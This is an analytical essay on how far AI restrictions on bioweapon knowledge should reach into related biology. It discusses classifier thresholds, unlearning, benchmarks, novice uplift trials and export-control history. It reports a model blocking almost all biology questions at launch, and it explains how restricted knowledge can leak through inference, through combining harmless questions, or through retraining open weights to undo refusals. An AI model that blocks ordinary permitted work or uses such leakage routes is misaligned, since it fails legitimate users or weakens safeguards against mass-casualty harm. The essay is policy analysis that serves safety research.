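# How far AI restrictions on dangerous knowledge should reach into related topics

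## What is restricted, and what counts as related knowledge

When Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. The system passed them to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but most of the people it turned away had no such aim, and some wanted to understand a lab result. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected to frustrate honest users and had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

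AI developers restrict what their models know or say about a few dangerous subjects, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but none of these subjects has a clear boundary. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Someone therefore has to decide how much related knowledge a restriction should cover.

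*Dual-use knowledge* has both legitimate and harmful uses. The *core topic* is the knowledge a restriction is meant to block, such as how to make a biological weapon. A *related topic* shares facts, methods or skills with the core topic but has mostly legitimate uses. The *boundary* separates what a restriction covers from what it leaves open. *Leakage* happens when someone reaches the restricted knowledge, or an equivalent, through topics or sources that stay open. *Collateral loss* is the legitimate work and learning lost because a restriction reaches too far. Leakage matters only to the extent that it provides *uplift*, the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what they could get elsewhere. For example, a model that repeats an encyclopedia entry on anthrax leaks something but provides almost no uplift.

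### Four ways of being related

"Related" covers at least four different relations, and a boundary that suits one of them may suit another badly.

The most obvious connection is that two topics share facts. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, point out that hazardous and benign virology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so the facts behind a vaccine also lower the barrier to a biological threat. To roughly estimate the overlap, they gave hazard-related biology questions and ordinary virology questions to versions of the openly available model Qwen2.5-14B that they had trained to refuse the hazardous ones. They recorded the model's internal state just before each answer and plotted the states in two dimensions. Of the ordinary virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The true overlap may be smaller, because reducing 5,120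 dimensions to two can make separate things look mixed. Even so, a filter that relies on vocabulary will clearly have difficulty separating the two topics.

Topics can also share laboratory skills. Much of what a biologist knows is never published, such as why a culture keeps dying or which step of a protocol usually goes wrong. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a test of this tacit knowledge, including questions that only people who have tried a protocol should be able to answer. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that every model it tested beat 63%, the score of a strong PhD-level expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Someone who learns to keep difficult cells alive for cancer research can use the same skill for other purposes, and a restriction defined by subject will not account for that.

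A third relation is that one topic can be a prerequisite for another. Engineering a virus requires cell biology, but almost no one who learns cell biology goes on to engineer a virus. Blocking such a distant prerequisite would hinder attackers, but it would also hinder all the other work that depends on it. The tradeoff changes for prerequisites closer to the dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats research on making known pathogens more dangerous as a "precursor" to developing new ones, and argues that removing the first from a model will also remove much of the second.

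Finally, a related topic may be part of the defence against the danger. Vaccine design, laboratory safety and the screening of DNA orders all require some idea of what an attack would look like. Li and colleagues think that knowledge is easier to restrict safely in biology than in computer security. They argue that most knowledge about computer security helps both attackers and defenders, whereas a model could lose the history of biological weapons programmes without much harm to work on countermeasures. That seems right for vaccine developers but is less convincing for treaty inspectors and emergency planners, who use this history in their work.

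One project can be related to weapons work in several of these ways at once. Developing live vaccines, for example, uses some of the same facts and skills as weapons work, and it is also a defence against such weapons.

### A ladder of subjects

Li and colleagues sort biological knowledge into three levels of hazard: general biology, expert-level virology and weapons. A slightly finer ladder has five rungs: cell biology, immunology, general virology, research on enhanced pathogens, and weapons. (Enhanced pathogens are ones that scientists have deliberately made more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them.)

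Every rung has honest users. Schoolchildren and people reading about their own illnesses use cell biology. Doctors, people with allergies and vaccine researchers use immunology. Hospital laboratories and public health offices use general virology. The fourth rung has fewer users: the researchers themselves, people who monitor circulating viruses for worrying changes, and the committees that decide whether such experiments should go ahead. Even the top rung is used by historians, arms-control inspectors, doctors preparing to treat victims, and intelligence analysts, including those who judged in a 2026 US assessment cited by Anthropic that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

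Higher rungs of the ladder have fewer honest users, and one malicious user could do more harm there, so most proposals put the boundary somewhere in the upper half. After Anthropic loosened its rules in August 2026, Fable 5 answered ordinary health and teaching questions but still routed virology questions to the weaker model. That puts the boundary roughly between the second and third rungs.

The ladder ranks whole subjects, so its ranking can be wrong for individual questions. The date a weapons treaty came into force is on the top rung but is harmless, while some questions in immunology, on a lower rung, are not. Li and colleagues found the same problem in chemistry, where a single topic, such as the synthesis of compounds, includes questions of very different hazard.

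### Where a restriction can act

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, describes the available safeguards and the limits of each. Five points in a model's life, from training to use, matter for deciding where to set the boundaries of restricted knowledge.

1. **Training data.** *Data filtering* removes material on chosen topics before training. The removed documents may also have taught the model about vaccines, and a dangerous ability can still emerge from combinations of harmless ones.
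2. **Weights.** *Unlearning* changes the numbers inside a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge. The change may be easy to reverse, and a model may work the missing knowledge out again from what remains.
3. **Model behaviour.** *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain questions while it keeps the knowledge. Further training can undo this.
4. **Outside classifiers.** A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and triggers a block. It can also stop legitimate scientific questions.
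5. **User access.** *Vetted access* loosens the restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The checks cost time and privacy, and impostors can pass them with stolen identities.

Restrictions differ in what they sort. A data filter sorts documents, long before users ask anything, and a classifier sorts requests. An access programme sorts people, so the same question can be answered for one user and blocked for another. Anthropic now sorts people this way with a single system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable with safeguards around it, and vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos.

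Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without classifiers or access checks, and can retrain it as they like. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge for the safety of open models. It leads developers of such models to rely more on filtering the training data, which is the least precise way to separate dangerous knowledge from related topics.

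### Two kinds of error

Wherever a restriction acts, it blocks some harmless requests (*false positives*) and lets some harmful ones through (*false negatives*).

A classifier can give each request a score *s* for how dangerous it looks and block everything at or above a threshold *t*. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests with *s* ≥ *t*, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests with *s* < *t*. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold can only raise the false positive rate and reduce the false negative rate, so no change to the threshold improves both.

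Because harmful requests are rare, catching a few more of them can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million biology questions a day and 100 of them are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 and blocks 1% of the harmless questions, or about 10,000. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 and blocks 10% of the harmless questions, or about 100,000. Catching nine more harmful requests therefore means blocking about 90,000 more harmless questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what one missed request could lead to, and for biological weapons a developer may well think it is.

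A better classifier gives harmful requests higher scores and harmless ones lower scores. The two groups then overlap less, so developers can set a threshold that catches more harmful requests and blocks fewer harmless ones. Until they have such a classifier, they can add a *safety margin* of probably harmless content that they deliberately block to catch harmful content near the boundary.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very wide margin and then retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. In the company's own tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic credits a more accurate classifier but also says the boundary moved, and either change would reduce the number of blocked requests. Distinguishing between them would require the false negative rates before and after, which Anthropic did not publish. It did check that the new classifier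 still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research content.

### Two question sets

To study a restriction, researchers need to measure both the hazardous knowledge it removes and the ordinary knowledge it damages. They often use two sets of multiple-choice questions, one for each.

The first is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. The current version has 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, past weapons programmes and enhanced pathogens. A public test of real weapons knowledge would be hazardous, so the questions cover harmless knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Two additional experts checked each question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export rules. The team also withheld 122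 questions that were too sensitive to publish and tested two models on them. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least when it is tested with questions in the same format from the same project.

WMDP-Bio scores still need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not mean it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. High scores are also common now. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 78% to 86% for four open models. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model in the forties may know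 very little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the companion chemistry set does not test whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting or could carry its knowledge through a multistep task, and this is also true of the biology set.

The second set, MMLU-Virology, represents the ordinary virology that a restriction ought to spare. It is one of 57 subjects in a general knowledge test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, using questions that students collected from free online sources. The virology set is a poor test because many of its questions are flawed. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 of them by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and found errors in 57. For about a third of the sample, the answer key was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60% on the whole sample and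 91% on the sound questions. A capable model can therefore lose only about 35 points before its score matches random guessing. The set also has only 166 questions, which gives a score near 55% a margin of error of between seven and eight points either way, so a modest drop after a restriction may be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether to count MMLU-Virology as benign. Lee and colleagues use it as their benign neighbour because it is so close to the hazardous material, while O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their measure of benign biology because its topics overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. A model that loses points on it may have lost knowledge a doctor needs, or knowledge the restriction was right to remove. Neither MMLU-Virology nor WMDP-Bio measures how much more an attacker could do with a model's help, or what a clinic or laboratory loses when a model stops answering.

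### Export licences and control lists

Governments faced the same problem long before AI developers did. An *export licence* is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad, and a *control list* is an official list of the goods, software and technology that need one. "Technology" includes know-how, so the lists restrict knowledge as well as machines. Where a list proved too narrow, governments added rules that apply when an exporter knows of a dangerous end use, and others that treat sharing technology with a foreign national at home as an export. Decades of practice have left a record of the burdens these controls impose and what they have failed to stop, while AI restrictions are too new to have such a record. The comparison is limited because a licensing officer can spend weeks on one named customer, while a classifier must decide in moments, usually with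 no information about the person asking.

In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department extended export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, ordering the company to obtain a licence before any export or transfer (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department lifted the requirement within three weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

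## How dangerous knowledge can be reached through permitted topics

Developers have reason to restrict topics related to weapons knowledge because removing that knowledge from a model usually leaves other ways to reach it. A model or a person may work out the missing fact from related facts (*inference*) or assemble it from pieces that are harmless individually (*combination*). Someone may already have published it (*outside supply*). Or the attacker may never have lacked the fact, because the hard part is the competence people pick up in any biology laboratory (*general skill*). Each route is a reason to restrict different topics, and the evidence is much better for some routes than for others.

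### Inference

A developer might delete every statement of a hazardous fact from a model's training data and still leave hints to it in, say, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Similarly, if an atlas omits Paris but still lists its distances from other cities, a reader with a pair of compasses can work out where it is. With this risk in mind, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can infer missing information from hints that remain in its training data.

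They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new documents. In one task they replaced the names of five cities, including Paris and Lagos, with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short statements, each giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a named one. All the named cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled ones, so no single statement revealed much. Afterwards they asked the models what the labels stood for, without showing the statements again or letting the models write out any reasoning. On average the models named the right city 56% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food of the unknown place from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

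Models did less well on the other tasks. Those that had seen only the results of coin flips gave poor estimates of how biased the coin was. Even so, the researchers could tell from those estimates whether a model had trained on a coin with a 70% or an 80% chance of heads, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5. Models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic functions could write down most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones and with combining two functions they had learned. When the hidden functions had no name, models performed poorly, though still better than the baseline.

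Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, and the models did worse than after fine-tuning. That suggests the inference happened during training, where it is hard to see. An auditor who searched the documents for the inferred fact would not find it.

The researchers doubted that models of the time could do this with anything relevant to safety, and their doubt seems right for 2024. A city's position is simple, and some 5,000 statements all pointed to it. There are probably fewer clues to a missing laboratory step, and in real training data they are scattered among unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, and both models are now old.

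Later work has identified some of the limits. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) discusses an experiment in which models trained only to choose the risky option could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about data they meet later. By contrast, *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* describes models that could not combine two newly learned facts from separate documents unless they reasoned in writing. They could do so when both facts were in the same document or prompt, or when they had learned one of them in their original training. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to take such steps without written reasoning, but only with a great deal of training data.

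These limits apply to silent reasoning. A model that writes out its steps can recall one fact, write it down and then combine it with the next, so the limits offer little protection against misuse. They are some help to a developer who hopes to notice the inference by reading what the model writes. The exception for facts from original training matters more for deciding where to draw the boundary. A model with a good general education in biology already knows one fact from many such pairs, so learning the other may be enough for it to make the inference. This is a reason to remove the topics closest to the dangerous one, because their facts make the missing one easiest to infer, but a much weaker reason to remove distant topics.

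### Combination

People can assemble dangerous knowledge by combining facts that are each permitted. A burglar can learn the floor plan of a house, the owner's holiday dates and the make of the lock from three people who each did nothing wrong in sharing them. Similarly, a weapons project could in principle consist largely of questions that a biologist might routinely ask, and the harm would come from which questions were chosen and in what order.

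This route is plausible but hard to measure. Knowledge tests such as WMDP-Bio cover one fact at a time, so they don't measure whether a model can combine facts. Laboratory trials mostly don't measure this either, since they split the work into separate tasks. Reflection, the developer of the open model Beam, came closer to testing it in November 2026, when it had novices write plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed. But the exercise compared help from Beam with help from another model, Kimi K3, so it could not show what either adds to an internet search. It was also too small for statistical significance, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

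Widening the list of restricted topics is a poor defence here. There are so many pieces that a restriction wide enough to stop people combining them would cover much of ordinary biology, and nearly everyone who asks about any one piece is honest. A safeguard is more likely to work if it is based on the whole conversation, or on who is asking and why. Export law has the same problem when several people each lawfully receive part of something that is controlled as a whole.

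### Outside supply

Restricting one AI model doesn't remove sensitive information from public sources. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much sensitive material biologists post openly. The team searched 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a public server for papers that journals have not yet reviewed. They used keywords for pathogens, toxins, techniques and policy terms from US oversight rules and an international control list, which matched 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research might let a pathogen infect new species. The model scored each paper three times, and the team flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

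They flagged 232, or 23%. That is a share of papers the keyword search had already picked out, so it doesn't directly measure the share in biology as a whole. If the 1,361 papers the model did not score resemble the ones it did, flagged papers would make up about 1% of the collection. The real figure could be higher, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the same work in other words.

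Keyword-selected papers averaged 1.16 across the criteria, against 0.02 for 500 random papers the search had passed over, so the scores do carry some information. But GPT-4.1's scores often varied between runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.40 for details relevant to weapons and only 0.33 for ways of making or acquiring dangerous agents. These criteria bear most directly on leakage, and Sharma and colleagues created them for the study and regard them as preliminary. No criterion reached 0.80, the usual standard for firm conclusions, and human experts did not check the scores on a large scale.

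The more basic limitation is that the study used titles and abstracts. An abstract summarises a result, while the details needed to repeat the work are in the methods section, the supplements and the code. How alarming an abstract sounds may therefore be a poor guide to whether the paper contains a detailed protocol or anything else useful to an attacker. The study shows that research on sensitive subjects is openly available, which few biologists would have doubted, but not that this research contains the missing piece of any weapon. Sharma and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does.

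Publication reduces the uplift a model can provide but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to find the right paper and understand it. An experiment in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) hints at how much finding the paper matters. Novices attempted difficult biology problems on a computer, with or without AI, and AI helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task for which everyone received the key published paper at the start. People with AI scored 0.53 on it and people without scored 0.58, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help on this task because participants no longer had to search for the paper, which is where AI helps most.

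The result is messy because the participants' instructions lacked a required section and some models refused to help. If the explanation is right, though, a model can provide uplift even when every fact it supplies is public. The result also suggests that what a person already has can matter as much as what the model learned in training, and even a model that was never trained on a topic can use a document pasted into the prompt.

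### General skill

Because so much laboratory know-how is tacit, an attacker may need help with troubleshooting more than additional facts. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures this kind of help. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a set of questions for testing when models refuse, describes the test as a step closer to laboratory work because it covers troubleshooting of dual-use virology methods. Test-takers must identify all the correct statements in a list, which makes guessing difficult. Expert virologists with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question scored 0.22. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model at the time outperformed 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

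In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, novices scored 0.05 on this test with the internet alone and 0.28 with AI, which was higher than the experts' score. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written tests, though each answered many questions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks that involved programming. Across all eight sets, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so any restrictions those models had in 2025 left most of this help available.

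Answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than fixing the experiment. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, the group gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but taught them no techniques. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The five tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks.

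Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished. The AI group did better on most individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

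The null result makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but leaves room for a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), in a commentary by a co-author of the trial, says that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. It also warns that trials like this may understate real-world help, because participants are slow to learn how to use the models and outsiders take months to build good tools around them.

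Smaller trials had similar results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift. In 2025, a laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten tended to favour AI but was too small to be conclusive. However, a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which combined a controlled comparison with expert testing, found an uplift ratio of 2.53. Results like this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards.

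Models that beat virologists on written tests helped novices little in the lab. One possible explanation is that the novices lacked practical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and watching someone handle cells may well teach more than reading about it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they and colleagues reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. One task began with a choice of materials, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the practical work. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the practical work with a choice that could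 have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

That figure probably overstates the novices' ability, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful at the bench. Even so, it suggests that much of the failure came from bad advice rather than poor lab technique, and models can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a later analysis in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance doesn't show that a novice could follow it successfully, and a repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would provide much better evidence.

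### If skill is the bottleneck

If attackers mainly lack general skill, restricting weapon-specific facts misses much of the uplift. Restricting help with general skills would prevent more of it, but would also deny help to the student whose cells keep dying and the hospital technician with a contaminated sample, who need the same help. Fable 5's launch rules, which blocked almost all biology questions, came close to this broader restriction.

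Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. SecureBio also took part in the reanalysis and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI.

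If that is right, blocking help with basic technique would achieve very little, since people can get it elsewhere, and would hinder many honest users. Expert judgement is the harder case. A model that supplies it could save an attacker years, and the Virology Capabilities Test suggests that models have a fair amount of it. But it is also what working scientists most want from a model, so no choice of restricted topics would keep it from attackers without also keeping it from scientists.

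Defenders of narrow restrictions reply that details still matter even when skill is scarce. Some of what people call tacit knowledge can be written down, or already has been in places few people look. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows that missing one such detail can ruin an attempt. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials for that task, 31 ended up with the wrong materials or method, which skilled lab work could not have fixed. The detail came from ordinary molecular biology, so this is not direct evidence about weapons. But a weapons project presumably involves its own decisions that general training in biology doesn't cover. Few honest users need a model's help with those, so withholding it would do little harm and could still stop people who have the skill to do everything else.

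That reply may also become stronger as laboratories change. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. People still built it, stocked it and fixed some of its failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that nothing in the work shows a novice could do anything dangerous there. But if such laboratories spread, more people will be able to get experiments done without having the skill to do the work, and not knowing what to ask for will become a larger part of what stops people from misusing the laboratories.

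## Control lists that reached too far: satellites, hacking tools and pathogens

An export control list sets its boundary by subject, but an entry for an item such as communications satellites tends to spread to the item's components, then to technical data, and then to services such as advice and repair. If a government controlled only the satellites, a foreign buyer could import the parts and assemble them. If it also controlled the parts but not the drawings, the buyer could use the drawings to make the parts. An engineer who explains over the phone why a part keeps failing may reveal more than the drawings would.

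Each extension of a control list blocks a real route to the controlled item, but it also restricts people who have less and less to do with the danger. Governments extended their lists for commercial satellites, hacking tools and dangerous pathogens so far that they later had to scale them back.

### The failed launches and the 1998 law

The United States keeps two main export control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and anything else the government chooses to treat as weapons, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's list covers dual-use goods under lighter rules. Commercial satellites have been on both, as John Hoffner (2020) recounts in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. From 1976 the government generally treated them as munitions. In 1988 it began letting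 American companies launch them on Chinese rockets, although a 1990 law passed in response to the Tiananmen Square killings required a presidential waiver for each launch. In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce list to ease the burden on industry.

In the same year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Another had failed a year earlier with a satellite for Hughes, also an American company. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would insure more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. Engineers from Loral and Hughes took part, but no US officials did. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the committee disputed the Chinese account of the failure and suggested two other possible causes. The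 Defense Department thought this had very likely led Chinese engineers to the real fault. Space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so the advice might also have helped China's missile programme.

Congress responded in 1998 with a law that put commercial communications satellites back on the Munitions List from March 1999, along with all related equipment. But the advice that caused the alarm was about the rocket, which the companies' satellite licences had never covered. Loral and Hughes had broken an existing rule, and both paid heavy fines. Congress reacted to a breach involving missile technology, the core topic, by widening the restrictions on satellites, a related one.

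This made some sense. Satellite sales brought American engineers together with Chinese rocket designers, and under the State Department's regime the government could require its own monitors at technical meetings. But the law applied equally to sales to Canada or France, even though no one there was repairing Chinese rockets.

### How far the satellite entry reached

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needed permission at every stage of dealing with a foreign customer, from marketing to returns. It could not begin technical discussions, or take part in bidding that involved them, until the State Department had approved an agreement. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the average wait for approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The same process applied whether the customer was in China or a closely allied country.

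Companies also avoided sales that the rules may not have covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) describes one company that turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian firm that made products for satellites. The Canadians said the magnets were not controlled, but the seller found the rules hard to decipher. The bureau, which runs the Commerce list, surveyed 3,780 organisations, and 118 of them reported harm from export controls even though they were not using the export system for space products. Some had probably given up on exporting after a bad experience.

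The controls seem to have affected universities more than companies. Of the universities that used the export system, 28% had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies. There were only 46 such universities, so the 28% figure is rough. One university said it could no longer launch educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners abroad did not want to deal with ITAR.

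A control list therefore also discourages work it doesn't cover. People who cannot tell whether a project is covered avoid it, and the penalties for a mistake give them good reason to.

### What the controls cost

The best-known evidence of economic harm is the fall in the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Air Force Research Laboratory also drew on a compulsory survey of 274 companies and business units, in which the 202 that replied reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR licensing. That was about 1% of the industry's total revenue but, by Hoffner's account, 17% of its foreign sales.

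Refusals explain little of this loss. Officials turned down only about 1% of ITAR applications, and companies blamed the lost sales mainly on the wait. The low refusal rate suggests that the list delayed a great deal of trade that the government itself considered harmless. The reviews may still have been useful, because officials could attach conditions to an approval and companies may not have bothered to apply for the most sensitive sales.

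The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated lost sales of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–12 by adding up the ranges that survey respondents had ticked. Most of those who reported a loss put it below $2 million, but two reported losses above $100 million each, which would account for about a fifth of the lower total. The annual average was lower than in the earlier survey, even though the later one covered far more organisations and asked about both lists.

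Neither survey could show whether a company would have won the sale without the controls. The companies had an interest in looser rules and could easily have blamed a lost contract on licensing. In the earlier survey, they also said that cost helped make 37% of the competing foreign products more attractive, and complained that European customers preferred to buy European.

### Hoffner's rebuttal

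Hoffner argues that reformers misread the market-share figures. By 2009, the American share was already returning to its earlier level. In 2013 it reached 69%, the highest since the data began in 1996, while satellites were still on the Munitions List.

Timing also weakens the reformers' comparison of revenue under light and heavy controls. The industry books revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR applied to them too, so the comparison is largely between two periods of heavy controls.

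The telecommunications industry also crashed. Around 2001 the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled plans for a large constellation. This worldwide slump could have reduced the American share because American manufacturers had supplied most of the satellites for the big low-orbit constellations and so had more to lose when those orders stopped.

Hoffner also doubts that "ITAR-free" satellites prove the controls backfired, as politicians often claimed. The French company Alcatel Space began to market these satellites in 2002 as containing no American parts that needed an ITAR licence. The first one brought in no revenue until its launch in 2005, after the American share had already fallen. The most profitable model was never ITAR-free, because some American suppliers had failed to get licences for its parts. By 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the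 whole line.

The rebuttal is strong against the claim that ITAR cost the United States its lead, but weaker as evidence that ITAR did little harm. The 69% figure is for a single year in a volatile series, and Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher without the controls. The revenue figures also include satellites built for governments, so a good year for Pentagon orders could raise the American share regardless of exports. Counting only commercial communications satellites in high, geostationary orbit excludes government orders and low-orbit constellations. On that measure, the American share of satellites launched fell from 72% in 1994–98 to 62% in 2002–06. That ten-point drop is less than half the headline drop, and subsidies and new competitors in Europe could explain some of it.

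Export controls did impose a more modest cost, which fell heavily on small companies. Complying with them cost the industry about $49 million a year, against annual sales of more than $35 billion. This came to roughly 1% of foreign sales for large companies that sold whole satellites or services, but 6% to 8% for suppliers of simpler parts and materials. The list covered these suppliers because it had spread from satellites to their components, though their work was usually the furthest from anything that could help a missile programme. These costs, the slow approvals and the research that universities gave up made a good case for reform, even without the claim of a lost market.

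### Taking satellites off the Munitions List

Congress had put satellites on the list by law, so no president could remove them without Congress. Attempts in Congress to loosen the rules failed in 2000, 2001 and 2004. In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system, and in early 2013 Congress allowed the administration to reconsider whether satellites belonged on the list. The looser rules took effect in November 2014.

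Defense Department reviewers went through the satellite category item by item. They kept an item on the Munitions List if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from American sources. The second test resembles asking how much uplift a restriction prevents, since withholding a part that a buyer can get from France achieves very little.

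Commercial communications satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to the Commerce list, as the Bureau of Industry and Security had set out in advance. Military spacecraft and 16 specific technologies did not move. The Commerce list was also broad (the Deemed Export Advisory Committee had complained that it was too broad), but under it exporters could send many of these items to NATO members and other close allies without an individual licence.

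The reform loosened controls on satellites, a topic related to missiles, but kept the ban on sales to China, whose missiles had caused the alarm. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible. But the ban also meant that the reform didn't help customers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites so they could launch them on Chinese rockets.

### Hacking tools

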